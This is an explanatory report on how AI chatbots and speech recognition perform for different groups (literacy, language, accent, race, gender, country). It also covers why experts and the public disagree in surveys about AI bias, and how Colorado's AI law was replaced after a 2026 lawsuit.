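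*Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) had four models choose or write explanations of maths and science problems for Indian and American students with different backgrounds, including different types of college. After correction for multiple comparisons, 209 of 928 differences were statistically significant. This shows that models adapt to a student's background, but a difference doesn't always mean that some students are served worse, because a simpler explanation may be what a beginner needs.

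None of these tests involved people who read poorly. A chatbot is of little use to someone who cannot read at all unless it can understand speech, so tests of speech recognition may be a better guide to how performance varies with literacy than tests of written prompts.

### Language and accent

People who write in less fluent English get slightly worse answers. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) used an AI model to translate real users' Chinese writing requests into English at different levels of fluency, then gave 5,000 of these prompts to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For each aspect of fluency kept in the analysis, a one-point increase on a four-point scale was associated with an increase in response quality of 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Going from the lowest to the highest level on one aspect would therefore add 0.12 to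 0.42 points. For comparison, a tenfold increase in model size added about 0.21 points.

The models rarely copied spelling and grammar mistakes, but they did copy poor organisation and a limited vocabulary, which is a problem for people who use chatbots to write better English than they can on their own.

One of the aspects was content, which includes how fully a request develops its ideas. A prompt that scores low on content may simply give the model less information, and a fluent speaker who wrote an equally thin request would have the same problem. Another language model scored the answers, and its scores correlated only moderately with those of human readers (0.55).

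Disparities between languages can be much larger, but they depend on the model. *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English–Swedish Medical Question Answering* (Molavi and Su, 2026) tested models on the same medical exam questions in both languages. Smaller models scored up to 12.4 percentage points lower in Swedish when they answered immediately. When they reasoned first, none scored more than 2.7 points lower.

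Models differed even more in Hausa, a major language of Nigeria and Niger. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026), five models small enough to run on local computers averaged 1.57 for clinical correctness in English and −0.03 in Hausa, where a negative score means harmful advice. Sickle cell disease was their best topic in English and their worst in Hausa. A frontier model, by contrast, produced fluent Hausa that followed medical guidelines. A clinic without a good internet connection might be unable to use the frontier model and have to rely on a local one that gives dangerous advice.

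The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) covers 14 African languages. All the models it evaluated did better in English than on average in those languages, but the size of the gap depended on the task. Gemini 2.0, an older Google model, sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. Translation into African languages was much harder for the models.

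Speech adds the problem of accent. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine speech recognition models on recordings of English in six accents. Every model had the most trouble with Indian and African accents. Researchers usually measure this with the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

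A transcript of a 20-word sentence with two wrong words, one missing and one added has an error rate of 4/20 = 20%.

Qwen3-ASR-1.7B performed most evenly across the six accents, with error rates between 4.4% and 8.0%. Whisper-large-v3, the largest version of OpenAI's system in the test, had an error rate of 19.0% on Indian accents, compared with 17.6% for a much smaller version. About half of the larger version's errors were words that nobody had said. It transcribed one speaker's "grow sea monkeys" as "go and see what happens". A similar mistake in a description of symptoms could mislead a doctor.

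When the researchers added silent pauses that made recordings 25% longer, the smallest Whisper model's error rate on African accents rose more than fourfold, while its rate on Canadian accents barely changed. The test treated African accents as a single group, so it can't show whether a system transcribes Kenyans more accurately than Ugandans.

*Connecting the Dots* (2026) found that speech recognition systems from 2021 to 2025 still did worse on minority accents of English than on standard ones, although performance on minority accents can improve.

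### Race and ethnicity

In speech recognition, performance has been measured by race for longer than by any other attribute. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues found that five commercial systems had an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. According to *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026), the gap persisted when speakers of both races said identical phrases, so differences in wording could not explain all of it.

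Ginjala and colleagues tested more recent models on recordings of Americans who all read the same sentences. Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group in all nine models, but the size of the gap varied greatly.

| System | Black speakers | White speakers | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five commercial systems, 2020 | 35% | 19% | 16 points | 1.8 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 10.2% | 9.4% | 0.8 points | 1.1 |
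| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% | 5.7 points | 3.0 |

Qwen3-ASR-1.7B made fewer mistakes with Black speakers than any other model in the test. It also had an unusually large relative gap between Black and White speakers, because it made even fewer mistakes with White speakers. A company that wanted the smallest gap might choose Whisper, but Qwen would make slightly fewer mistakes with Black customers.

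Whisper performed unequally across ethnic groups despite its small gap. Its highest error rate for any group was about three times its lowest, so a group other than white speakers must have had the lowest rate, at only about 3.3%.

The 2020 and 2026 figures come from different recordings, so comparing them only roughly shows progress. The newer test used scripted speech, which removes differences in grammar, such as the habitual "be" of African American English ("she be working"), that earlier research linked to recognition errors. It may therefore understate the errors Black Americans encounter when they speak freely. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) concludes that larger models and more training data have not closed the gap.

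Tests of medical chatbots have produced conflicting results on race. Young and Matthews tested 17 models, in 24 configurations, on cases of acute and chronic pain in patients of four races and both sexes. The prompts signalled identity by either a label or a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. In the 50 cases written by clinicians, nearly all differences in the models' pain estimates were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The few differences that remained significant under a less strict correction, applied within a single model, favoured Black patients.

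Changing the model made far more difference than changing the patient. Depending on the configuration, between 6% and 93% of responses gave the same White male patients the high dose of an opioid, a strong painkiller.

The study is weaker evidence on opioid recommendations than on pain ratings, because its smaller first part could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in those recommendations. The models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were small or older ones, such as GPT-4.1 mini, and the prompts required short answers in a fixed format. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that bias can appear in a model's explanation even when its final answer stays the same, for example as an assumption that a patient will not take medicine as prescribed. Young and Matthews saved the models' explanations but did not analyse them.

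Omar and colleagues, by contrast, found large differences when they gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases in 32 versions each. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models more often directed patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. The models recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as for other groups. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes the differences as medically unsupported.

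The two results can both be right because the studies tested different models on different decisions. A model might rate pain evenly but still send some patients for unnecessary tests. Omar and colleagues' result also shows that bias can lead to more care. A needless invasive procedure puts a patient at risk, even though the patient would appear favoured if we only counted services.

Almost all of this evidence concerns racial groups in the United States, so it can't show whether a health chatbot treats a Yoruba patient differently from a Hausa patient in Nigeria.

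### Sex, gender and the sound of a voice

In the pain study, Young and Matthews found no reliable difference between women and men. In an earlier study of emergency care, they found that changing a patient's gender altered the decisions of five commercial models in 9.9% to 43.8% of cases. These percentages include changes in either direction and random variation, so they don't show whether the models treated women or men worse.

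How much speech recognition performance differs by gender depends on the recordings. Ginjala and colleagues found hardly any difference between men and women in recordings of varied sentences, but when everyone read the same sentences, one model's error rate was 2.4 times as high for one gender as for another.

A voice can also affect what a chatbot assumes about its user. *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (Holtermann, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that process speech directly instead of first turning it into text. Each of the 1,370 recordings had a counterpart in which a speaker of the other gender, with a similar age and accent, said the same words. The models had to choose the better description of the speaker from pairs such as "lawyer" or "legal assistant" and "logical" or "emotional".

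Gemini 2.5 Pro stereotyped the most. Its log odds ratio for professions was 0.63, which means the odds that it chose the stereotypically male job were about 1.9 times as high for a man's voice as for a woman's. For example, if it chose "lawyer" for half the women, it would choose "lawyer" for about 65% of the men. When the researchers gave it the same words as text with a male or female name attached, the odds ratio fell to about 1.3. Most of the other models also stereotyped more with voice than with text, but three of the eight showed no significant bias.

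Models that were better at recognising a speaker's gender tended to stereotype more. When high voices were lowered in pitch, the models chose adjectives similar to those they chose for naturally low voices, which is good evidence that pitch itself affected the result. But the models had to pick one of two words even though nothing in the recording revealed the speaker's job, and a chatbot giving medical advice may never make such a choice. The experiment measured stereotyping and did not test whether women got less accurate answers.

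Holtermann and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 US residents through Prolific. All were native English speakers, and half were at least 60 years old. Of these respondents, 34% said they would use chatbots more if they could speak to them. But 43.6% said they would avoid a voice system that inferred attributes such as gender and ethnicity to shape its responses. Among people who had never used a chatbot, 43% were strongly concerned about such inferences, compared with 8% of daily users. Women were more hesitant than men.

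The researchers fear that this kind of inference will drive away the people voice was supposed to help. That is plausible, but people who have never used a chatbot may dislike AI with or without voice. The survey also recruited people online, so it probably included few who cannot read. Those people have the most to gain from voice and might be more willing to accept its drawbacks.

### Country and income

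The effect of a user's country is hard to separate from the effects of language and education. In the test by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, Claude scored about three points lower on the science questions when a highly educated user was Iranian, while GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed essentially no difference by country for highly educated users. The large drop appeared when the user was both Iranian and poorly educated.

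Models' performance also varies with the country a question is about. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes a test in which models did well on questions about everyday culture in the United States but much worse on questions about everyday culture in Ethiopia. The Ethiopian questions were in Amharic, so the models may have struggled with the language, the subject or both.

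National income was among the attributes that most worried the African experts, but no test seems to isolate it. Researchers have instead varied the income of individual patients. Omar and colleagues found that models recommended advanced imaging, such as CT or MRI scans, more often for high-income patients. In another emergency-care test that Young and Matthews review, homelessness led to harmful changes in a patient's priority, but race, language and insurance did not. Ginjala and colleagues compared speech recognition errors across three socioeconomic groups. Depending on the model, the error rate for the worst-served group was 1.1 to 2.2 times that for the best-served group.

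### Rural location, age, disability and religion

There is very little evidence on whether AI performance depends on where a patient lives. *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality of Large Language Model–Generated Nursing Care* reports systematic differences among 9,600 care plans that GPT-4 wrote for 96 imaginary patients, who differed in residence, sex, age, income and education. But a label for residence can't reproduce a poor phone connection, a regional dialect or a clinic without a scanner. If rural location affects performance mainly through such conditions, researchers would have to test AI in rural clinics to measure the effect.

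Age affects the accuracy of speech recognition, but Ginjala and colleagues found that the age group with the most errors depended on the type of model. A company therefore cannot assume that because one product works well for older people, another will too. Earlier research found that Whisper is less accurate for children, whatever the size of the model.

Religion came near the bottom of both groups' rankings in the African study. Yet Kearney and colleagues found that in some applications, users' religion affected the responses to at least half of the questions. This finding has the same weaknesses as their results on race, and it is about whether answers differed, not whether they were worse. Still, it is a reason to test the effect of religion before dismissing it.

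Disability is the largest gap in the testing. None of the major tests of speech recognition or medical advice described here compared people with and without disabilities, although speech recognition could clearly fail for someone whose condition affects their speech.

### Expectations and evidence side by side

A disparity in a test is not yet a harm to a user, but Zhou and colleagues note that people who get a poor first answer must spend extra time and effort to reach the result that others get at once.

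Databases of AI incidents come closer to recording harm than measurements of performance do. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) counted 9,001 events since 2016 in which an AI system directly or indirectly harmed someone. But companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents that the researchers could match to the companies' financial filings. A patient who gets bad advice in Hausa may also never learn that the English version was better. A lack of recorded incidents is therefore weak evidence that a disparity is harmless.

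The table shows whether measured performance depends on each attribute that African experts ranked highest or that members of the public most often expected to make a tool work worse for them. "Mixed" means results conflict or a disparity appears in only some kinds of system. "Untested" means no study described here isolates the attribute's effect on performance.

| Attribute | Who expected it to matter | Evidence | What researchers have measured |
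|---|---|---|---|
| Literacy and education | Experts | Mixed | Older chatbots were less accurate for invented users with little schooling; no test of people who read poorly |
| Language | Experts | Supported | Small models gave harmful advice in Hausa; the disparity is much smaller in the best models |
| Race | Experts and public | Mixed | More speech recognition errors for Black Americans; conflicting results in medical advice; little evidence from Africa |
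| Rural or urban location | Experts | Untested | Care plans for imaginary patients, but no test of AI in rural clinics |
| National income | Experts | Untested | Tests cover the income of individuals, not countries |
| Country of residence | Public | Mixed | One older chatbot was less accurate for Iranians; models knew less about Ethiopian than US culture |
| Country of birth | Public | Untested | Answers varied with users' region of birth, but the test did not measure accuracy |
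| Colonial history | Public | Untested | No direct test |

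## Why the two groups answer differently

Researchers have measured few of these attributes well, so a gap between experts and the public doesn't show that either group is wrong. The wording of a question can produce a gap even when the two groups agree. Respondents also differ in what they can observe, in background and in training, which can affect their answers. No study has separated these causes, but published figures put rough limits on several of them.

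### How wording can create a gap

In a hypothetical country, 30% of adults read poorly. A health chatbot gives wrong advice in 15% of its conversations with them and 5% of its conversations with everyone else. Every expert and citizen knows these figures. Researchers ask the experts how the chatbot affects different groups, but they ask members of the public how it affects them personally.

| Who answers | Question | Share who say yes |
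|---|---|---|
| Experts | Will the chatbot work differently for different groups? | 100% |
| Public, random sample | Will it work worse for you than for others? | 30% |
| Public, screened for schooling and English | Will it work worse for you than for others? | Almost 0% |

The gap is 70 points with a random sample and nearly 100 with a screened one, even though nobody disagrees. The African health study resembled the screened sample because it required respondents to have a secondary education and good technical English. Only about 4% of them expected their literacy to make an AI health tool work worse for them.

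Answers from people who read well are harder to interpret. The chatbot's average error rate in the imaginary country is 0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 5% = 8%. A graduate who compares herself with this average should say that the chatbot will work better for her. But if she compares herself with most of the people she knows, who also get wrong advice 5% of the time, she should say it will work the same. The question did not specify a comparison, but in a note to their chart, Asiedu and colleagues assume the national one, explaining that "better" reflects how well off their respondents were relative to others in the same country.

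How much of the gap the wording explains depends on whom respondents compared themselves with. For literacy, 90% of the experts expected a difference and 36% of the public did. If respondents compared themselves with the national average, those who shared the experts' view would mostly have answered "better", and the wording explains almost none of that 54-point gap. If they compared themselves with people like them, "the same" was a well-informed answer and the wording could explain all of it. The size of the expected difference also matters, because an expert could call a tiny disparity "very likely" while a member of the public who expected the same disparity might reasonably answer "the same".

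Wording of this kind can't explain gaps in surveys that put the same question to both groups, as the German one did. It also can't explain the results of *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), a study in which AI experts and registered US voters judged 18 scenarios of harm to society as a whole. In this study, the voters rated the risks, including the collapse of civilisation, as more likely than the experts did.

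### Personal risk and group risk

Even members of a disadvantaged group tend to report more discrimination against the group than against themselves. The psychologist Faye Crosby wrote in 1984 about the denial of personal discrimination. In 1990, Taylor, Wright and Moghaddam questioned Haitian and South Asian women in Canada, two immigrant groups that had faced a lot of discrimination. They asked about discrimination based on race, culture, gender and being a newcomer, and found strong evidence of this gap between reports of group and personal discrimination.

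Other researchers have since found it in different groups. Adolescents with a Turkish family background perceived more discrimination against their group than against themselves, according to *The impact of perceived ethnic discrimination on mental health*. In *“Cat Ladies” and “Mama’s Boys”*, single women and single men reported similar amounts of personal discrimination, but the women thought that single women as a group were treated worse than single men. Asking only about personal discrimination would have missed this difference.

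Psychologists disagree about the cause. Crosby proposed that people play down their own disadvantage. *Do We Stand Together?* describes the possibility that people instead exaggerate the discrimination against their group because this makes collective action more likely. *Comparative processes in personal and group judgments* (1999) supports a third explanation, that people use different comparisons when they judge themselves and when they judge their group. The study covered high-status and low-status groups and found the discrepancy for privilege as well as discrimination. A reluctance to admit misfortune would not explain the discrepancy for privilege.

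The third explanation also fits the African survey best. A Ghanaian nurse who thinks about how AI will work for her may compare herself with other nurses, but if she thinks about how it will work for Ghanaians, she is more likely to compare them with Americans. Her answers could differ widely without her denying or exaggerating anything.

People can also be too optimistic about their own future. In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked college students how likely various events were to happen to them compared with their classmates. On average, they rated good events as more likely and bad events as less likely. Any one student could have been right, but they could not all have better prospects than their classmates.

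There is some evidence of a similar pattern in attitudes to AI. The table combines figures from Pew Research Center's *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (2023), survey of workers (2025), and *More Americans think AI will take people’s jobs than 2 years ago*, and from Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026).

| What Americans expect from AI | For workers or society | For themselves |
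|---|---|---|
| A major effect on workers (published 2023) | About 60% | 28% |
| Fewer jobs or job opportunities | 64% of adults (2024) | 32% of workers (published 2025) |
| A negative impact (published 2026) | 40% | 31% |
| A positive impact (published 2026) | 16% | 23% |

In every row, people thought AI would affect them less, or more favourably, than it would affect others. This isn't necessarily a mistake. If AI eliminates a fifth of all jobs, most workers would be right to expect that there will be fewer jobs and that they will keep their own. The two figures on jobs also come from different surveys, one of adults and one of workers.

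None of these questions was about bias, but they give an idea of how much answers can shift between a general question and a personal one, from 7 points to about 32. If the largest shift applied to the African survey, it would account for a little over half of the 54-point gap on literacy.

In the image study by Rastogi and colleagues, the closest test involving biased output, both white and Black raters thought other people would find the pictures more harmful than they themselves did.

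General optimism explains the African answers less well, because it should have led people to expect better treatment for every attribute. Respondents were optimistic about literacy, and most had good reason to be, but they were much less optimistic about their race, their country or its colonial history.

### What one user can see

Chatbot users seldom see the answers other people get. Suppose everyone in the imaginary country has ten conversations with the chatbot. About 20% of the people who read poorly would get no wrong advice (0.85¹⁰ = 0.20), while about 40% of the people who read well would get some (1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40). Personal experience would therefore mislead many people in both groups about which group the chatbot serves worse, even if everyone could recognise bad medical advice. A researcher who compared 1,000 conversations from each group would find about 150 failures among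 the people who read poorly and 50 among those who read well.

In *AI, Bias, and Inclusion*, Talukdar and Salmani (2026) had GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, write 360 short stories about a day in the life of people in nine professions, without specifying anyone's sex. Of the 40 stories about a doctor, 27 had a male main character. A model equally likely to choose a man or a woman would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time. But someone who asked for three stories and got three male doctors could not conclude much, because the same unbiased model would produce that result one time in eight. Some stereotypes are easier to notice. The nurse was a woman in 36 of 40 stories, and the construction worker was a man in 38 of 40.

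The researchers then surveyed 100 students at Mount Royal University in Calgary during the winter semester of 2026. Of these students, 89% agreed that AI can be biased, but only 41% said they had experienced it themselves. Another 37% were unsure and 17% said they had not. When the researchers asked whether AI had ever treated them differently because of their accent, 3% said yes, 28% were unsure and 63% said no.

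The 3% figure is not an estimate of how often AI mistreats people with accents. A chatbot can't hear the accent of a student who only types, and a student who speaks to one doesn't know how well it would have understood someone else. The 28% who were unsure may have recognized the limits of what they could know better than the 63% who said no.

The sample was also small (100 students) and unusual. It was 71% male, which Talukdar and Salmani think reflects the university's computing and mathematics programmes, so these students probably knew more about AI than the public does. The main results include 15 students who failed an attention check. Without them, the gap between awareness of bias and trust in AI, the study's central measure, was 64 points instead of 57.

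Users can spot an unfounded assumption in a single answer, without a comparison. When one student asked ChatGPT about acne, for example, the answer described him as a Black male although he had never mentioned his race. Users usually can't tell from one answer that a diagnosis is less accurate.

People who have experienced discrimination elsewhere do not necessarily suspect AI of it. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Systems* (2021), a review, describes interviews with people from marginalised groups, most of whom were unaware of algorithmic unfairness even though they had faced discrimination in daily life. In another study it covers, however, many participants brought up discrimination by race, gender, location and socioeconomic status when they discussed algorithms in public services. Lay people can clearly think about bias between groups, at least when they are discussing decisions in public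 services.

A user's own result can also affect her judgement. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) started from the hypothesis that a favourable outcome would matter more to people than whether an algorithm was biased against particular groups. It cites an earlier experiment in which people allocated 75% to their group when others could see their decision, but only 30% when the decision was private. Algorithmic decisions are usually private too. The 2021 review warns that measures of fairness based on users' feedback have to allow for this preference for favourable outcomes. For example, if a bank surveyed only its successful loan applicants, they might rate its program as very fair.

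People with limited information should be more likely to feel unsure than confident that AI is fair. This roughly matches what McClain and colleagues found in the US, where many members of the public chose "not sure". The German survey didn't offer that option, and its six-point scale had no midpoint, so people without an opinion had to lean one way or the other.

This matters for the largest expert-public gap on bias in that survey, which concerned the prediction that AI would prefer certain groups. On the scale from −100 to +100, experts gave an average answer of 67 and the public 13. Suppose a fifth of the public agreed with the experts and everybody else picked an answer at random. The random answers would average zero, so the public's score would be 0.2 × 67, or about 13. The real answers were surely less random, but an average near the middle of the scale can reflect widespread ignorance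 as easily as widespread disagreement.

None of this explains why consumers reported more bias than experts did when Pfohl and colleagues showed both groups the same medical answers. The experts' knowledge of research on bias evidently did not lead them to report more of it.

### Who becomes an expert

Experts differ from the public in sex, race, age, education and politics as well as in knowledge. Jakesch and colleagues tried to estimate how much sex and race mattered in their survey of ethical values. Women made up 40% of their AI practitioners and 52% of their census-matched public sample, while Black respondents made up 2.2% and 15%. Women and Black respondents tended to rate the values as more important than other people did, so a group with fewer of them should give lower ratings. The researchers attribute about 15% of the gap between practitioners' and the public's overall importance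 ratings to these differences in sex and race.

One can roughly reproduce this figure from their published statistical model, averaging over the seven values:

- Effect of having fewer women: 0.12 × 0.045 = 0.005
- Effect of having fewer Black respondents: 0.13 × 0.042 = 0.005
- Remaining difference between practitioners and the public: 0.062
- Share explained, before rounding: 0.011 / (0.011 + 0.062) = 15%

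So even if the company behind a product hired enough women and Black people to match their shares of the surrounding population, its staff would still rate these values lower than the public does, unless the new recruits differed from existing staff in other ways.

Politics affected the results in the opposite direction. Among practitioners, 52% leaned liberal, compared with 26% of the census-matched sample. Liberals were 10% more likely than conservatives to pick fairness as one of their five most important values and 15.5% more likely to put it ahead of performance. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that political leaning explains about 27% of the difference between practitioners' and the public's views of fairness. It helps explain why practitioners picked fairness more often than the public did, but not why they rated it lower, since liberal respondents rated it higher.

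Respondents who reported personal experience of discrimination rated fairness about as highly as others did, after adjustment for background. They were more likely to put fairness ahead of privacy but not ahead of performance. This may not conflict with the medical study, in which Black consumers reported bias more often than white consumers, because noticing bias in an answer is a different task from ranking fairness among other values. The statistical model also adjusts for race and sex, which may capture part of the same experience.

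All the characteristics in the model, including the scenario people were judging, together account for only about 12% of the variation in fairness ratings. So two white liberal men in the same job could easily disagree with each other more than the average practitioner does with the average member of the public.

Other studies have different imbalances.

| Survey | Women (experts / public) | Another difference |
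|---|---|---|
| African health study | 38% / 40% | 74% of experts had a master's, doctoral or professional degree, compared with 11% of the public |
| German survey | 21% / 52% | Median age was 36.5 for experts and 51 for the public |
| US values survey | 40% / 52% | 52% of practitioners leaned liberal, compared with 26% of the public |

Sex can hardly explain the gap in the African study, where the two groups had almost the same proportion of women. It can't explain the German gap on favouritism either. That gap was 54 points on a 200-point scale, and the share of women differed by 31 percentage points between the two samples. For sex alone to produce the gap, German men would have had to score about 174 points higher than women. In the US survey by McClain and colleagues, female experts worried more about bias than male experts did, so a German sample with more women might have shown a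 larger gap.

Age may explain the difference better. The median German expert was about 15 years younger than the median member of the public, and in the medical study the youngest consumers reported bias three times as often as the oldest. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the German study, compared the two groups' average ratings without adjusting for age or sex. It concluded that expertise "significantly influences" the responses, but the data show only that experts answered differently.

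### Training, employment and knowledge of AI

Training could affect people's answers by teaching them facts about bias or what to look for. In the values survey, respondents who were familiar with user experience research, which studies how people use products, rated fairness 0.055 higher. Practitioners rated it 0.057 lower than the public, a difference of similar size. Familiarity with machine learning made no significant difference. People who study users may learn to notice which people a product works badly for, but those who already cared about this may also be more likely to choose such work.

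The difference between physicians and health equity experts in the medical study supports the same conclusion. Both groups had professional knowledge of health, but on the mixed set of questions the health equity experts reported bias nearly three times as often as the physicians. If a hospital wanted a chatbot checked for bias, the result could depend more on which profession it asked than on whether it asked professionals.

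The German survey gives a rough idea of how much specific knowledge might matter. On average, experts rated the 71 predictions about 12 points more likely than the public did, although the public gave higher scores to some, such as AI making people lonely. This average difference could account for a little under a quarter of the 54-point gap on whether AI will favour certain groups. Some of the rest may reflect how people used the scale, because the experts' scores varied much more between predictions than the public's did. Still, the public's score of 13 for favouritism was almost identical to its average for all predictions, whereas experts thought favouritism much more likely than most of the other predictions. Knowledge of research on biased data is the most natural explanation for the experts' higher score, although the vague wording may have contributed.

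Knowing more about AI does not always make people more worried about it. Brauner and colleagues cite a study in which people with more education and more knowledge of ChatGPT saw greater risks in AI, but also two others in which education or familiarity with technology was associated with greater trust. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025), a US study, compared members of the public with more and less knowledge of AI, and each group mentioned AI bias 18 times. The less knowledgeable participants tended to focus on personal or immediate effects and give simpler examples. Perhaps knowledge affects whether people see bias as something that happens to groups more than it affects whether they think of bias at all.

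Experts who build AI for a living might think well of their colleagues' work, and *Implications for Governance* raises the possibility that AI experts' lower estimates of risk reflect complacency or optimism. This could help explain why the experts in the survey by McClain and colleagues thought better of AI designers than the public did. But it can't explain why German academics whose careers depend on AI were so much more likely than the public to expect favouritism. If self-interest made their answers more favourable to AI, the gap would have been even larger without it.

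### What older research on risk adds

Psychologists were comparing how experts and lay people judge risk long before anyone surveyed them about AI. The best-known account is a 1987 article by Paul Slovic, which drew on rankings reported in *Rating the Risks*. Researchers had asked experts and three lay groups (students, members of the League of Women Voters, and members of a club for active citizens) to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Participants gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so an item with a score of 200 was judged 20 times as risky.

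The League members and the students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item on the list. Experts considered it much less risky, but rated X-rays, surgery and swimming riskier than the lay groups did. The experts' scores closely followed the number of people each activity kills in a year. The lay scores were only moderately related to deaths and more closely related to how much people dreaded an activity and how likely an accident was to be fatal.

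When researchers asked lay people how many deaths nuclear power would cause in a disastrous year, almost 40% expected more than 10,000. An official safety study had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 immediate deaths. Lay people therefore disagreed with experts partly about facts, and not simply because they overestimated deaths in a normal year. They also disagreed about whether "risk" means only the average number of deaths or includes the possibility of a catastrophe. Similarly, two raters can agree on every fact about a medical answer but disagree about whether it is biased because they define "bias" differently.

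The lay groups in the older research also disagreed with each other. The club members ranked nuclear power eighth, so a researcher who had recruited only them would have found a much smaller gap between experts and the public, just as the gap is smaller for the crowdworkers in the values survey.

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, evaluated the nine empirical studies on the subject and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately. The early studies had methodological weaknesses. In the more recent ones, experts and lay people also differed in social and demographic characteristics that are related to judgements of risk, so the researchers could not tell what expertise had contributed.

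Most of the AI studies have this second problem. Asiedu and colleagues compared a highly educated group with a less educated one, and Brauner and colleagues compared a young, mostly male group with an older, gender-balanced one. Jakesch and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, race, education and politics, and practitioners still rated five of the seven values significantly lower than the census-matched sample did. This is the best evidence that a gap can remain after accounting for Rowe and Wright's objection, but most of the practitioners had volunteered through Twitter, and adjusting for age or politics cannot correct for that.

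The claim that experts are more accurate had an even weaker basis. Wright, Bolger and Rowe point out in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements* that only one earlier study had tested it, using 15 experts from a mixture of fields. The AI studies provide little better evidence. Pfohl and colleagues had only 20 experts, and most of those who rated the false claim about skin thickness reported no bias. The African experts may be right that literacy matters most, but nobody has tested a health chatbot on Africans who read poorly.

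To meet these objections, researchers would need to ask both the group-level and the personal-level question of experts and of lay people similar to them in age, sex, education and politics. They would tell respondents whom to compare themselves with and let them answer "I don't know." They would then have to test the AI tool on the groups that respondents named, which would be the most expensive step.

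## Who should decide which groups to protect first

Nobody can test an AI tool on every group it might serve badly, so someone has to decide which groups to prioritize. Legislatures and companies currently make most of these decisions. Literacy and rural residence ranked high with both experts and the public in the African health study, but lawmakers have mostly left them out of the rules that apply to AI bias.

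### The attributes that laws name

European Union directives forbid employers to discriminate by sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age or sexual orientation. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights lists more grounds, including language and property, but mainly binds EU institutions and national governments when they apply EU law. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, a 1981 treaty that nearly every African country has ratified, also covers language, ethnic group and "fortune", meaning wealth.

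When New York City began enforcing its law on automated hiring tools in July 2023, employers needed an independent audit that compared a tool's results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. An employer could comply without learning whether the tool rejected older applicants or applicants with disabilities at higher rates.

Colorado's first AI law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Enrolled* (2024), had a much longer list. Its definition of algorithmic discrimination covered age, disability, ethnicity, race, religion, sex, veteran status, limited proficiency in English and several other attributes. The law's replacement, the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, has no list of its own and relies on the state's existing anti-discrimination laws.

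| Law or treaty | Race or ethnicity | Language | Disability | Literacy | Rural residence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU directives on employment | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| EU Charter | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| African Charter, general list | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| New York City audits | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Colorado, 2024 (repealed) | Yes | Limited English | Yes | No | No |

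Employment law can reasonably leave literacy off its list of protected attributes, because many jobs require reading and an employer may fairly prefer an applicant who reads well. That reason does not apply to a health chatbot, since nobody should have to read well to get a correct diagnosis. A hospital that borrowed its list from employment law would therefore miss literacy.

### What happened to Colorado's list

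Colorado's 2024 law never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it on 9 April 2026, and the US Department of Justice joined the case on xAI's side. According to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a legal guide, the department argued that requiring companies to mitigate algorithmic discrimination violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. On this view, when a company corrects its software to help one group, it treats members of other groups unequally.

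A federal court paused enforcement of Colorado's AI Act on 27 April, and the governor signed its replacement on 14 May. The law firm Davis Polk says in *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* that the new law leaves out mandatory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and a duty of reasonable care. The National Law Review says the new law eliminates the obligations on algorithmic discrimination that were at the centre of the lawsuit.

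The new law mostly concerns transparency. If AI materially influences a decision to refuse someone a job, a home, a loan or a public benefit, the company has 30 days to explain the AI's role in plain language. The explanation must be reasonably accessible to people with disabilities and people with limited English. Plain language also helps people who read poorly, but the company doesn't have to check whether its software makes more mistakes about them.

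Developers must tell their customers about a system's "known limitations". A developer who has never compared error rates between groups has no known disparity to report, so this duty could discourage testing. Hospitals and other health providers covered by federal privacy law are exempt from most of the act, except when they make employment decisions. Chatbots that only give information are also exempt if nobody markets them for important decisions and their terms forbid such use. A health chatbot like the ones in the African survey could easily fall outside the law.

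The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as California's new rules on automated decisions (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). It is less clear when Colorado can enforce it, because accounts of the state's promise to delay enforcement differ. According to Chambers, the state agreed not to enforce the 2024 law or any replacement until the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The law firm McDermott, in *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*, describes the promise as covering the 2024 law.

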